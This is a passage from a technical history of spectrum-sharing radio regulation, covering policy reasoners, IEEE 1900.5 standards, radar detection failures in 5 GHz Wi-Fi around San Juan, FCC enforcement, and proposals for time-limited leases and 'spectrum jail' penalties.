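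Evidence can also be accurate but irrelevant. In the earlier television example, the listen-before-talk rule would have let the radio behind the ridge transmit at 10 mW, enough to spoil the picture at a house one kilometre away. John Powell of the National Public Safety Telecommunications Council described a harder case to Urgent Communications. Police surveillance equipment sends signals designed to escape detection, so a radio may well conclude that the channel is free.

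BBN addressed the problem of faulty sensors by putting the sensor inside the accredited part of the radio, where a laboratory could test its accuracy and hold the maker to the result. In SRI's design, however, the readings reach the policy reasoner through the strategy reasoner, which is outside the accredited part. A faulty strategy reasoner could attach an old reading or one from another channel. Either would satisfy the listen-before-talk rule as SRI printed it, because the rule requires only that some reading be low enough and does not tie the reading to the time or frequency of the transmission.

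This gap matters more for a learning radio. If training rewards a strategy for the amount of data it sends, and low readings get transmissions approved, the strategy may learn to submit the lowest reading available, even if no one programmed it to. Designers can close much of the gap by requiring a recent reading from the requested channel and by having the certified sensor sign its readings with a secret key, so that the strategy reasoner cannot alter them. Neither measure would help with the house beyond the ridge, where the reading was recent, genuine and from the right channel.

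A strategy reasoner might also ignore the reply. Wilkins and colleagues specified that it must not transmit without approval, but that requirement cannot guarantee that uncertified software will comply. Filip Perich of Shared Spectrum addressed this with an enforcement component inside the accredited kernel. The strategy reasoner's commands must pass through this component to reach the transmitter, and it blocks those that the rules do not permit. Compliance then no longer depends on the strategy reasoner following instructions, though it still depends on the evidence.

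The rules themselves may also permit harm. Denker and colleagues noted that a rule writer could raise the sensing thresholds in an emergency to open more channels, which would make interference more likely. The reasoner would still keep the radio to the policies in force, "whatever those might be". It guarantees that the radio follows the policies, but the regulator remains responsible for whether following them protects anyone.

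### One transmission at a time

Some rules limit the combined interference from many transmissions. If a hundred radios each request approval from their own policy reasoner to use a satellite ground station's whole interference budget, every reasoner can correctly approve, though together the radios would exceed the budget. A rule writer can prevent this by giving each radio a hundredth of the budget, but then a radio transmitting alone has to keep its power 20 dB lower than the full budget would allow.

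A similar problem arises over time within a single radio, for example when a rule might let it transmit for one second in every ten. A stateless reasoner keeps no record of when the radio last transmitted, so the strategy reasoner has to include this in the request. CoRaL's vocabulary included a maximum time on the air and a minimum pause, but a stateless reasoner cannot check whether the radio kept to the figures it gave for its previous transmission. Rules that depend on past sensing have the same difficulty. Denker and colleagues suggested a rule requiring a channel to have been quiet for some number of seconds, with the history stored in the module that prepares the requests.

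The designers could have moved a small amount of memory into the accredited kernel. A timer that forces a nine-second pause after each second of transmission has few states, so a laboratory can test it thoroughly. The argument against memory is much weaker for such a timer than for a general reasoner that records whatever its rules might later need. However, a timer inside one radio cannot account for the other ninety-nine radios.

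### Testing the whole radio

Certifying parts separately also assumes that parts which work alone will work together. The US Army's communications research centre at Fort Monmouth and the Naval Research Laboratory developed a way to test the whole radio instead. Boksiner, Chang and colleagues presented it at a military conference in 2010, in *Testing of Policy-Based Dynamic Spectrum Access Radios*.

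In their set-up, cables connect at least four radios through attenuators, which weaken the signals as distance would. One instrument reproduces the background signals of a real location, another introduces an incumbent's signal on the channel in use, and a recorder captures the whole band continuously. The testers load a policy, switch on the incumbent's signal and measure how long the network takes to leave the channel. They also measure how long it takes to resume on another channel, which may depend on the number of radios. Makers specify how quickly their radios must leave a channel, but Boksiner and colleagues insisted that someone independent measure it, because incumbents need the figure to decide whether to share their frequencies.

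Other tests check whether the radio does what its policy requires. The testers simulate movement across a boundary by feeding the radio false satellite-navigation signals, change the time of day, and compare the power its sensor reports with the power they supplied. This last test can catch faulty sensor readings that a policy reasoner would accept. Another test checks whether several radios can find a hidden node by sharing their readings. The team also recommended repeating the tests in cities, in hilly country and at sea.

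The tests included one with several policies in force at once, which complicates the arithmetic of *m* + *n* + 1. Ten policies can be active in 1,023 combinations. If approved policies can interact in unexpected ways, approving each one separately is not enough, and testing every combination would bring back the workload that the common checker was supposed to remove. Logical analysis of the rules could find some conflicts without laboratory tests, which is one of the better reasons for writing them in a formal language.

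### The IEEE 1900.5 standards

IEEE, the engineering association that publishes the Wi-Fi standards, took up the XG architecture in 2008. Its 2011 standard, 1900.5, kept the strategy reasoner and the policy conformance reasoner. *IEEE DySPAN 1900.5 Efforts To Support Spectrum Access Standardization*, by Grande, Zhu and colleagues, describes two other components: a management point, similar to those in ordinary network policy systems, and a policy enforcer. The working group had also intended to define a rule language, but at first it only listed the requirements for one. Grande and colleagues warned that a language meeting all of them would require very heavy computation.

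One requirement is that the language support two kinds of negation. Under logical negation, a statement is false only if the reasoner can prove it false. Under "negation as failure", a statement is false whenever the reasoner cannot prove it true. The difference matters when a rule allows transmission only if no radar is present and the radio has not listened for one. If the rule writer uses logical negation, the reasoner refuses the transmission because it cannot prove that the radar is absent. If the rule writer uses negation as failure, the reasoner treats the radar as absent because it cannot prove that one is present, and it approves the transmission without any evidence.

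IEEE published a rule language in 2020 as standard 1900.5.1. IEEE now considers that language "too limiting" and the 2011 standard "not so useful" for guiding development, and is revising both. Its main complaint about the language is that a policy engine should return a set of permitted choices for the strategy software to narrow down step by step, not just check the candidates that a radio proposes. SRI had planned something close to this with its conditional reply. The revised language is also supposed to come with limits on computing time, since radios have to decide quickly.

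A companion standard, 1900.5.2, which IEEE revised in 2024, covers interactions between systems, which a reasoner inside one radio cannot assess. Each system's operator describes in machine-readable form the spectrum it uses and the interference it can tolerate, and standard calculations show whether the descriptions are compatible. A spectrum manager can therefore examine many transmitters together before authorising another. The result depends on the quality of the data and on operators' willingness to disclose how they actually use the band and how vulnerable their receivers are. Military users in particular may prefer to keep this information secret.

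## Radar avoidance in 5 GHz Wi-Fi, 2003–2019

In the summer of 2006, while vans carried the XG radios around Fort A.P. Hill, companies began selling 5 GHz network devices with dynamic frequency selection (DFS). These devices had a simpler version of the XG radios' job. They had to avoid radars by following fixed rules, without learning. Government engineers had spent years working on the certification test, but within three years some of the devices were interfering with the radars that warn airports of dangerous winds.

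*Lessons Learned from the Development and Deployment of 5 GHz Unlicensed National* (Sanders, Drocella and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest account of dynamic frequency selection (DFS), written by four NTIA engineers who had worked on it throughout. It traces the idea to 1996, when NTIA suggested that unlicensed 5 GHz radios should monitor their channels for radars. The FCC opened parts of the band the next year without requiring monitoring. By 2000 manufacturers wanted to sell the same products worldwide, and European regulators favoured radar detection. In 2003 a treaty conference opened 5250–5350 and 5470–5725 MHz to wireless networks on condition that they used DFS, which required no changes to the radars. The FCC adopted matching rules that November.

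Wireless internet providers put much of the equipment on roofs and hilltops to carry traffic between remote customers and a wired connection. Some of it used protocols other than Wi-Fi, but the same DFS rules applied.

### The procedure and its threshold

A network consists of an access point and its clients, the devices that connect through it. US rules require only the access point to detect radars, because makers could not put detection into cheap clients. The clients follow its choice of channel. The procedure has four steps:

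1. Before using a channel, the access point listens for 60 seconds without transmitting. If it detects a radar, it chooses another channel and starts again.
2. While the network is running, the access point keeps listening in the gaps between data packets.
3. If it detects a radar, the whole network must leave the channel within 10 seconds. During the move it may transmit for 200 milliseconds at first and about 60 milliseconds over the remaining time.
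4. The network stays off that channel for 30 minutes, and the access point must then listen for another 60 seconds before using it again.

The access point must respond to radar signals of at least −64 dBm, or at least −62 dBm if its own e.i.r.p. is below 200 milliwatts. Both thresholds apply to the power received within one megahertz by an antenna with a gain of 0 dB.

This threshold has to protect a receiver that the access point cannot observe. The calculation works because a signal loses the same power in both directions. Suppose the radar transmits at power P₁ and the access point at P₂, the radar's antenna has gain G towards the access point, and the path loss is L. The access point then receives P₁ + G − L from the radar, and the radar receives P₂ + G − L from the access point. Subtracting one from the other gives

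power at the radar = power at the access point − (P₁ − P₂)

The gain and the path loss cancel, so the access point needs no information about how far away the radar is or where its antenna is pointing. *Case Study* (Carroll, Sanders and colleagues, 2012), the last of three NTIA reports on interference to airport radars, gives the radars' transmitter power as 84 dBm, or 250 kilowatts. An access point transmitting one watt (30 dBm) is 54 dB weaker. If it receives the radar at −64 dBm, the radar receives it at −118 dBm, about 7 dB below the noise in the radar's receiver. NTIA's experiments had shown that radars begin to lose targets when interference reaches 6 dB below the noise.

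That example puts the whole watt inside the radar's one-megahertz bandwidth. A signal 20 MHz wide would put only a twentieth of its power there, so about twenty such devices could operate at the threshold. The calculation does not cover a client with a clearer path to the radar than its access point has. The rules permit such a hidden node, although Sanders and colleagues knew of no actual case.

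### Thirty trials with simulated radars

Three manufacturers' prototypes failed to detect the test signals at NTIA's laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, in spring 2004. Government engineers concluded that most of the detection programs recognised only the individual radar signals listed in the draft test, so they insisted on varying the pulses at random in the next round, over the industry's objections. Some of the manufacturers' engineers had thought they needed to detect only one radar. According to Sanders and colleagues, those engineers realised their mistake only when they came to Boulder and saw the pulses.

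In the resulting test, a signal generator sends bursts of radar-like pulses to a network that is carrying data. The FCC's 2016 version has these pass marks:

| Simulated radar | Trials | Detections required |
|---|---|---|
| Four types of short pulse | 30 for each type | 60% for each type and 80% overall |
| Long pulses that sweep in frequency | 30 | 80% |
| Pulses that hop between frequencies | 30 | 70% |

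For a short-pulse type, 60 percent means 18 detections in 30 trials. Suppose a device detects a given type exactly half the time, and the trials are independent. Its chance of passing is the chance of getting at least 18 heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin:

P = Σ C(30, k) / 2³⁰, summed from k = 18 to 30, ≈ 0.18

Such a device therefore passes about 18 percent of the time. If its maker could submit it four times, the chance of at least one pass would be 55 percent. A device this poor on all four types would fail the 80 percent rule, which requires 96 detections in 120 trials, because it would average only 60. But a device that is perfect on three types and detects the fourth half the time needs only six detections of the fourth type to meet the 80 percent rule, so passing depends only on the 18-in-30 rule.

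Occasional random misses matter less than a 60 percent pass mark might suggest, because a device gets another chance to detect the radar on each sweep. An airport weather radar turns about once every 20 seconds, so a device's initial 60-second check covers three sweeps. A device with an even chance of detecting each sweep would miss all three one time in eight, and would miss ten in a row only about one time in a thousand. A device that never recognises a particular radar is much more dangerous, because repeated sweeps do not help and more trials with the same simulated pulses would not expose the problem.

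### Tracing the interference in San Juan

The weather radars at issue, called Terminal Doppler Weather Radars, operate between 5600 and 5650 MHz near 45 US airports. They detect wind shear and microbursts, violent downdraughts that can crash an aircraft as it lands or takes off. In 1985 an airliner flew into a microburst on its approach to Dallas–Fort Worth, and 137 people died.

Early in 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noticed interference at several of these radars. It was worst in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where blacked-out wedges on the display hid the weather in those directions. NTIA engineers joined FAA and FCC staff there for two weeks that March. *Case Study* (Carroll, Sanders and colleagues, 2010) describes how the team traced the sources of the interference.

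The team first recorded the ten directions in which the wedges appeared. They then partly dismantled the radar and measured the incoming signals at three points in its receiver. The measurement at the antenna, ahead of the radar's filter, was essential because the filter can make a signal seem to be on a different frequency. The signals from nine directions had the timing of unlicensed network equipment and were 6 to 25 dB stronger than the receiver's noise. The tenth signal was broadband noise from a cruise ship. With help from the FCC's local agent, the team then searched rooftops and towers for the transmitters.

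Weak radar signals could not explain the failures. The devices at three of the sites were not hidden nodes, since the radar's pulses reached them at between −15 and 0 dBm, at least 47 dB above the detection threshold, or 50,000 times the power needed for detection. The designers of DFS had expected devices to receive pulses only in short bursts as the main beam swept past. But on one roof 14 km from the radar, enough energy leaked from the sides and back of the radar's antenna to keep the pulses above the threshold nearly all the time, even when the beam pointed out to sea.

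The team tested one unit on a roof, tuned to the radar's frequency. It listened for the required 60 seconds, detected nothing and began to transmit. It detected the radar after three minutes in one trial and five in another. When the engineers turned its antenna away from the radar, it transmitted for 15 minutes without detecting it, until they switched the unit off. Yet at the FCC's San Juan office, another unit of the same model detected the laboratory's simulated pulses immediately every time. The engineers could not confirm that both units had the same firmware, so the comparison was only suggestive.

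A second maker's device missed both the real radar and the simulated pulses. It had no FCC label, and it let users turn detection off, which US rules prohibit. A third maker's device detected the simulated pulses, but the team could not arrange to test it against the radar.

### Real pulses and certification pulses

Later in 2009, NTIA tested devices under controlled conditions in Boulder to compare how well they detected the pulses used for certification and generated copies of the weather radar's own pulses (Carroll, Sanders and colleagues, 2011, *Case Study*). It usually ran 30 trials for each. The table gives the percentage of bursts that some of the devices detected. The last three columns are for different intervals between radar pulses, in microseconds (µs).

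| Device | Certification pulses | 518 µs | 838 or 898 µs | 3,066 µs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker A, model 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maker A, model 3 | 100 | 73 | 0 | 0 |
| Maker A, model 4 | 100 | 0 | 66 | 43 |
| Maker A, model 4, revised firmware | 100 | 100 | 73 | 93 |
| Maker F, model 1 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| Maker G, model 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Maker A's model 2 had a perfect score on the certification pulses but detected none of the copies. The engineers then tested the devices on a spare weather radar in Oklahoma City. Five models, including the one with revised firmware, detected that radar at every interval tried. Maker A's model 2 detected it only at the shortest interval, where it had detected nothing in the laboratory. The laboratory and field results differ at that interval, but in both tests the device detected nothing at the longer intervals, even though it had passed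 the simulated test.

The certification pulses had the right width, one microsecond, and almost the right shape, but the wrong spacing. The FCC's test had always used an interval of 1,428 µs for this radar type, while the radar used 22 intervals between 518 and 938 µs and one of 3,066 µs. Maker A's engineers had most likely written a program that looked for the spacing in the test. Government officials had objected to this kind of design in 2004, but the random variation they won did not cover the spacing of these pulses.

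The FCC, NTIA and the industry spent many months designing replacements, which Carroll and colleagues set out in 2012. In one half of the new test, the laboratory picks 15 intervals at random from the 23 that the radar uses. In the other half, it picks 15 more at random between 518 and 3,066 µs, in 1 µs steps. The number of pulses in a burst also varies, from 18 to 102. A program that recognises only a list of known intervals should do badly in the second half, because its author cannot know which intervals will come up. The FCC's 2016 procedure includes both halves.

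Even devices that detected the radar correctly could interfere with it, a problem that better pulses did not solve. The original rules required a network to leave the radar's channel but let it move to the adjacent one, and transmitters leak some energy outside their own channels. One San Juan device operating 10 MHz from the radar's frequency produced interference 6 dB above the receiver's noise. When its operator moved it another 10 MHz away, the wedge disappeared within minutes.

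Regulators could not have set the right separation between devices and radars in advance, because it depends on how quickly a device's emissions fall off outside its channel, which nobody could measure until manufacturers had built the devices. In 2012 Carroll and colleagues estimated that some transmitters in a radar's main beam would need to be about 30 MHz from the radar in frequency and 5 to 10 km from it on the ground. They also calculated that an access point tuned 30 MHz from the radar and listening across one megahertz could detect the radar only within 3.3 km. Beyond that distance, it could interfere with a radar it could not detect. The FCC later required devices to listen across more of their channel and made the limit on stray emissions about 10 dB stricter.

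### Operators' changes and new firmware

NTIA attributed most of the interference to gaps in the test or to changes operators made, without estimating how much each contributed. Some operators changed a setting so that radar detection no longer ran. Others fitted antennas that the maker had not certified with the device, often to reach more distant customers. In San Juan the team also found an illegally imported transmitter with no DFS. Sanders and colleagues suspect that opening the band to legal equipment encouraged such imports, but they admit this may be a coincidence.

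Operators could also weaken radar detection on devices that let them choose how to divide time between transmitting and listening. FCC certification tests used 55 percent listening time, and at that setting maker A's model 2 detected every certification pulse burst. With 40 percent listening time, it detected 80 percent of the bursts. At 25 percent, the typical setting suggested in its user manual, it detected only 40 percent and would have failed certification.

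In response, the FCC suspended new certifications for nearly three years while engineers investigated. Manufacturers locked the setting that had allowed operators to avoid detection and used special antenna connectors. Government and industry set up an online database to coordinate equipment near the weather radars. In 2014 the FCC required manufacturers to secure the software of all unlicensed 5 GHz equipment of this kind.

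Stopping owners from modifying a device does not prevent mistakes in the maker's own updates. In 2008, before the San Juan investigation, NTIA and the FCC found a certified product that had stopped detecting radars because of a firmware change. NTIA found a second example, Maker C's device, in the 2009 laboratory tests. The model had passed certification, but the unit tested in Boulder had later firmware and detected none of the certification pulses or radar copies. The maker supplied an update after the FCC contacted it. Carroll and colleagues found that the updated device detected all ten bursts of certification pulses and all 24 radar signals, each tried once.

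The FCC's procedure for new software in declared software-defined radios would not reliably have caught this, even in the Wi-Fi products it covered, because makers could report a change to radar detection only if they knew about it, and these makers did not. Few could check, because NTIA's own test system had taken two engineer-years to build, at a cost of about $650,000 in 2019 dollars. Sanders and colleagues found no way to rule out such faults in advance. In practice, the way to find out was to release the firmware and see whether it interfered with a radar.

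NTIA buys some devices from shops to look for these faults, which gives a more realistic sample than asking manufacturers to supply them. But it can test only a handful a year and cannot afford the professional models that cost more than $3,000, so nobody knows what proportion of devices in use would still pass. The San Juan investigation can't be used to estimate that proportion, because the engineers there were looking for devices that were causing trouble. Carroll and colleagues judged that only a minority of all DFS devices interfered with the weather radars.

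### The tracking radars at Cape Canaveral

Interference also reached the radars that track rockets at launch sites on both US coasts. Air Force reports documented cases in the low hundreds at Cape Canaveral, Florida. Staff traced them to hotels, restaurants, homes and cruise ships. Some of the ships had stopped directly in front of the radars for lifeboat drills.

Tracking radars follow one object with a narrow beam. A strong enough signal from elsewhere can pull the antenna away from the rocket. Staff reported that this had happened during launches. Safety officers use several independent tracking systems to predict where a rocket would fall. If interference disabled the radar tracking and the rocket's satellite-navigation beacon then failed, they might have to destroy a rocket that was flying normally. Sanders and colleagues present this as a risk but report no case of it.

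About a tenth of the interference was in a band where DFS was compulsory. Radar operators there aimed the main beam straight at devices to make them leave the channel, but none did. NTIA believes pulse spacing was again the cause. To track a rocket at 500 nautical miles, a radar must wait about 6.2 milliseconds for each echo before sending the next pulse, which limits it to 160 pulses a second. The slowest pulses in the certification test came at 326 a second. The revised test for weather radars did not help, because its random intervals went no higher than 3.066 milliseconds, about half the spacing of the tracking radars' pulses.

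This omission arose partly because the test's designers had not asked the radar operators which pulse rate they used. At long range, the operators almost always use the lowest. The tracking radars can also send 320, 640 or 1,280 pulses a second, and NTIA suspects that someone reviewing their characteristics saw these higher rates and assumed that the test covered them. Random testing protects only against variation within the range its designers choose.

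The other 90 percent of the cases were in a neighbouring band that the FCC had opened before DFS existed. Although the most important tracking signals used that band, the FCC never required radar detection there, so no improvement to the DFS test could have prevented those cases.

Asking people to switch their devices to another channel did not work for long. When one operator left a channel, another began using it. Some devices lost their new channel setting in a power cut and restarted on the old channel, often without their owners noticing. Investigators then had to find the same transmitter again.

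### Fifty-three enforcement actions

Developers of DFS had not expected to need much enforcement. Between January 2007 and September 2019 the FCC published 53 actions, nearly all over interference to airport weather radars. Sanders and colleagues list them one by one, and they fall into these groups:

| Action | What it does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of apparent liability | Proposes a penalty | 17 |
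| Notice of unauthorised operation | Warns an operator about illegal transmissions | 17 |
| Forfeiture order | Imposes a fine | 9 |
| Consent decree | Settles a case on agreed terms | 7 |
| Order on a petition for reconsideration | Answers a challenge to an earlier decision | 2 |
| Public letter | Tells users of interfering devices to stop | 1 |

Each of the 53 actions is a step in a case, so one company can appear several times. The FCC fined Ayustar, an internet provider in San Juan, in January 2010 and ruled on its petition that November. It proposed a new penalty in July 2011 and settled with the company in 2013. Companies in Puerto Rico account for 22 of the actions, partly because mountains there make radio links attractive and put them in the radar's line of sight. Most actions were against operators, but four of the seven consent decrees were with equipment makers: Motorola, Airspan,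 Axxcelera and RADWIN.

The number of actions is a poor measure of how often DFS failed. The FCC publishes only completed investigations that led to public action, so the list leaves out devices that nobody traced and operators who moved when asked. The list does show that the problem lasted, because in 2019, ten years after the San Juan investigation, the FCC proposed four penalties, all against companies in Puerto Rico.

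Enforcement also depends on finding the transmitter, and the radar display can mislead investigators. In Oklahoma City, a single device produced wedges on the display in several directions, some on the opposite side of the radar, and sometimes none in the device's true direction. FCC and Air Force teams built equipment to read the network names that Wi-Fi devices broadcast, which helped greatly. But the rules did not require devices to broadcast a name, and to find those that didn't, investigators had to take bearings and knock on doors.

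### NTIA's eleven lessons

Sanders and colleagues drew eleven lessons from all this. Six mainly concern testing, two concern people who sell or operate equipment, and two concern change after approval:

| Lesson | Main concern |
|---|---|
| 1. Developing a new sharing method can take a decade | Planning |
| 2. Governments must pay for testing and surveillance as long as the devices are in use | Later change |
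| 3. A new sharing method may cause extra interference at first | Testing |
| 4. Auditors may need to look for uncertified devices on sale | Sellers |
| 5. Some operators will disable protections if they can | Operators |
| 6. Engineers for the incumbents and the newcomers need to meet in person | Testing |
| 7. A dedicated test facility may be worth building before launch | Testing |
| 8. Some requirements remain unknown until the devices exist | Testing |
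| 9. Flaws in a test may appear only after many models are in use | Testing |
| 10. Tests must be demanding, because makers tend to build only what passes | Testing |
| 11. Engineers may need to revise the technology after launch | Later change |

The tenth has the best evidence. Maker A's model 2 detected every certification burst and none of the radar copies, which is hard to explain unless its designers built it for the test. The ninth includes the most useful proposal, which is to release a new kind of device first at a few sites near radars, correct the test, and only then allow general sale. A single 60-second check on a San Juan roof exposed maker A's device. The choice of sites would have mattered, because a trial near weather radars would still have missed the tracking radars' slower pulses.

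The list is weakest on firmware updates. Both lessons on later change recommend continued work by engineers, and the second also recommends permanent funding, but neither specifies what a maker should have to prove before releasing an update. A trial before launch cannot cover software not yet written. NTIA's spot checks can find a bad update only after customers have installed it, and only if NTIA happens to buy that model.

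### Stricter choices in Europe and Canada

European rules require some clients to detect radars as well, which reduces the hidden-node problem. The European standard, EN 301 893, also requires devices to listen for ten minutes instead of one on channels that overlap the weather radars' frequencies. The San Juan radar took six minutes to cycle through all its antenna angles and pulse intervals, so a ten-minute check would have covered a complete cycle, though it would not have helped a device that could not recognise the pulses.

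Canada bars unlicensed equipment from 5600–5650 MHz. This replaces a context-dependent rule with a fixed limit, so a laboratory need not simulate a radar. However, Wi-Fi loses 50 MHz of spectrum even hundreds of kilometres from the nearest weather radar, and the ban does not protect radars on other frequencies.

The United States still requires DFS in both bands it originally covered. The FCC opened the 6 GHz band to Wi-Fi in 2020 without requiring DFS. It relied on low power indoors and required more powerful outdoor equipment to get its channels from a central database.

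## Certifying that a radio can be switched off or punished, 2007–2014

Radar detection and the policy gate both require someone to show, before a radio goes on sale, that it will act correctly. Several engineers proposed that the laboratory instead check only that an outside authority could silence the radio, either by letting its permission expire or by punishing it after it had interfered. The maker could then change the channel-selection software without anyone's approval.

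Woyach's 2013 doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, *Building trust into light-handed regulations for cognitive radio*, argued for this using the example of a network that might share the television bands well but could never pass a conventional test. Its radios listen for broadcasts in many places and decide together whether a channel is free. Suppose buildings or hills hide a broadcast from any one radio 30 percent of the time. If what blocks each radio is unrelated to what blocks the others, the chance that ten radios all miss the broadcast is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But if their owner puts all ten behind the same building, they will all miss it and may interfere with televisions receiving it. A laboratory cannot know where the owner will put the radios, so nobody can prove in advance that the network will stay silent when it should.

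A regulator that insists on proof must therefore ignore the benefit of cooperation and require every radio to detect the broadcast alone. The FCC did this in 2008 by requiring each device to detect signals as weak as −114 dBm. According to Woyach, this meant that radios relying on sensing could use almost none of the unused television spectrum. A policy gate would not help, because it cannot detect when all the sensors contributing to a reading are in the same shadow. Woyach also expected regulators to take a decade or more to approve a new gate for each new sensing technique.

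Instead of requiring proof before deployment that a radio will obey the rules, a regulator can penalize violations afterwards. Regulators already used penalties, such as the FCC's fines for radar interference, but only as a slow supplement to certification. Someone had to complain, and investigators had to find the transmitter, which could take days to years. Woyach compared conventional certification to building an airliner that is stable by design. Some fighter aircraft are unstable and would crash without constant computer corrections, but the instability makes them perform better. Similarly, a regulator with fast, automatic enforcement could approve radios that it could not prove safe, but it would depend on that enforcement continuing to work.

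### Leases that expire without a signed renewal

The simplest outside control is a time limit. Chapin and Lehr proposed building one into each radio in *Time-Limited Leases For Innovative Radios*, a 2007 conference paper from the radio company Vanu and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each radio would hold a spectrum lease, a permission to transmit that expires unless a signed message renews it.

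A small, separate unit inside the radio enforces the lease. It contains a processor, a clock with its own battery, and a memory that holds a table of permissions. Only this unit can set the transmitter's frequency and power, so the main software has to send it a request for every change, which the unit checks against the table. In Chapin and Lehr's example, one row allows one watt between 840 and 850 MHz until 8 a.m. on a specified date, and another allows half a watt between 2400 and 2500 MHz with no time limit.

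To renew a lease, the responsible authority sends a short signed message that states what the radio may do and until when. The unit checks the signature before it updates the table, so the message can travel over any connection, even an insecure one. When a lease ends without renewal, the unit checks the transmitter's current settings and switches the transmitter off if they are no longer allowed. In the example, the radio would lose the 840 MHz band but could keep using the 2400 MHz band. A regulator could thus permanently approve a radio's simple functions and put only its experimental ones on a lease.

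This unit is a policy gate with very few rules. Chapin and Lehr considered using the rule language from DARPA's XG programme but judged that the software needed to interpret it was probably too complex to verify for this purpose. A table of frequencies, powers and dates is much easier to check. As with the XG gate, the kind of software that produced the request does not matter.

The clock needs more protection than in an ordinary computer, because an owner who could set it back a week could transmit for an extra week. The unit must therefore not accept the time from the radio's main software. It can take the time from its own satellite-navigation receiver, signed messages or its battery-powered clock. If the clock may be five minutes slow, the unit should stop the radio five minutes early.

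A regulator could instead install a "kill button", a command that turns radios off. But a radio that is switched off or out of range when the command is sent will miss it, and may start transmitting again later. With a lease, a radio that loses contact stops transmitting when the lease expires, but a fault in the renewal system also silences compliant radios. Chapin and Lehr expected useful leases to last from hours to months, because with a much shorter lease, a brief network failure could shut down the radio. Later databases for television channels used a similar principle, since radios had to consult them again every 24 hours.

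### Provisional approval

In *Time-Limited Leases in Radio Systems*, a shorter version of the paper, Chapin and Lehr (2007) suggested a new category of certification based on leases. A maker whose radio was too complex to test thoroughly could apply for a three-month approval. If the radios in use caused no trouble, the maker could renew for twelve months and then for three years. Each longer period would require stronger evidence, and months of safe operation would count toward it. The regulator could also announce a date for changing a band's rules, knowing that by then every leased radio would have either received an update or lost its permission.

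Chapin and Lehr expected the regulator to delegate sending renewals to the maker in many cases, with legal penalties for renewing the lease of a radio that had caused harm. An online service could add the regulator's signature to each renewal and keep a copy. This would not stop a dishonest maker from building in a secret way of extending leases, a risk Chapin and Lehr accepted.

Provisional approval could have limited how long the firmware faults in radar-detecting Wi-Fi equipment lasted. Under renewable leases, equipment running a faulty version would have stopped working within months unless its owner updated it. But somebody would still have had to notice the fault, because a regulator that hears of no trouble will renew the lease.

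Longer renewals also make less sense for a radio that keeps learning. Three months without interference is good evidence about the next year if the software stays the same, but a radio that continues training may no longer follow the decision rules that produced that record. Short leases would still limit how long a newly learned fault could last.

### Objections to leases

Chapin and Lehr acknowledged that a lease makes sense only where some period of misbehaviour is acceptable, such as limited interference with a non-essential commercial service. They still required thorough testing before sale for radios that could interfere with life-critical communications. Airport weather radars would presumably need the same protection, because a lease that expires the following month would not help a pilot who flies into a microburst.

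The other limit is that the regulator must be able to trace interference to the radios that caused it, or it will not know which leases to end. This can be hard because advanced radios may interfere only briefly, and the harm may come from the combined transmissions of several makers' products. Chapin and Lehr suggested that each radio log its recent decisions and send the log to investigators on request. Investigators could then collect logs from radios near the disturbed receiver and identify the likely sources of the interference.

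They also answered four objections from buyers, makers and regulators:

- **A ship at sea may be unable to renew.** Its owner can buy a radio without leases, or one that loses only its advanced functions when a lease expires.
- **Makers could hold customers to ransom.** A maker might charge for renewals or refuse them to force an upgrade. Chapin and Lehr proposed clear contracts, renewal by an independent body, or refunds for radios that stop working early.
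- **Makers might test less carefully if they can fix faults later.** They replied that nobody can make such complex radios free of faults, and that the threat of losing a lease gives makers a new reason to comply.
- **Regulators could use renewals to impose taxes or arbitrary rules.** They could commit themselves in advance to a renewal price for the life of the radio, or leave renewals to the makers or an independent body.

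The refund is a good protection against ransom because it makes refusing to renew a lease expensive for the maker, though a bankrupt company can neither renew nor pay. It also conflicts with safety, since a company that owes its customers money when their radios stop has a strong reason to renew the leases of faulty ones. An independent body would have less to gain from renewing or refusing.

### Operation tokens and jail tokens

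A lease ends on a fixed date however the radio has behaved. Woyach, the thesis supervisor Anant Sahai and colleagues had been working since 2008 on a penalty imposed only after a radio is caught interfering. This penalty, called spectrum jail, bars the radio from transmitting for a set time on every band it uses, including those where it has not interfered.

Woyach proposed to implement this through the spectrum databases that regulators were introducing. A radio would regularly ask a database for an "operation token", a signed permission to look for free channels. The token would not list the free channels, and the radio could find them in any way its maker liked. If the radio was caught interfering, the database would answer its next request with a "jail token", which would keep it silent. A laboratory would only have to check that the radio obeyed the tokens.

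Letting the radio find its own channels matters where an incumbent comes and goes quickly. Suppose the incumbent transmits at random in 30 percent of time slots, and the database can send a message only once every ten slots. If the database assigns the channel, it can safely do so only when all ten slots will be empty, which happens with probability 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3 percent of the time. On average, 70 percent of slots are empty, but a radio has to find them for itself.

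### The sentence that makes honesty pay

The threat of jail works only if cheating costs the radio more than it gains. In its simplest form, the condition is

pJh > g

where p is the chance of being caught, J the length of the sentence in time slots, h the value of each slot lost in jail, and g the gain from cheating once. If g = 1, p = 0.2 and h = 0.5, each slot of the sentence costs the radio 0.1 on average, so J must exceed 10.

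Woyach derives these values from a model in which the incumbent transmits in each slot with a certain probability. An honest radio spends part of the slot sensing and transmits only if the incumbent is silent. A cheating radio skips the sensing and always transmits, and the regulator may catch it when the incumbent is also transmitting. The regulator may also convict an honest radio by mistake, for example when noise or another radio caused the interference. Woyach assumes the radio maximizes its transmission time, so its best strategy is either to always cheat or to never cheat.

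Jail alone cannot deter every radio. Suppose an incumbent transmits 90 percent of the time and a radio spends a tenth of each slot sensing. The band is free 10 percent of the time and the radio can use 90 percent of each free slot, so honest sharing gives it 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 percent of the band. If the regulator catches 80 percent of interference but also convicts an honest radio in 10 percent of the slots in which the incumbent transmits, no jail sentence, however long, makes honest sharing better for the radio than cheating. Longer sentences also hurt the honest radio, which is sometimes wrongly convicted and has little to gain from staying out of jail.

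Woyach therefore required every radio to have a "home band", either unlicensed or its own, where it need not look for an incumbent. This gives it a lawful alternative to sharing and something to lose in jail. Let β be the value of a slot in the home band, compared with 1 for a slot in the incumbent's band. A radio that uses both bands and cheats gains 1 in each slot it is free, compared with staying at home, and loses β in each slot it spends in jail. It goes to jail when the incumbent is transmitting and the regulator catches it. The thesis's result is that no radio gains by cheating if

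J > 1 / (Pₜₓ,ₘᵢₙ × P_catch × β)

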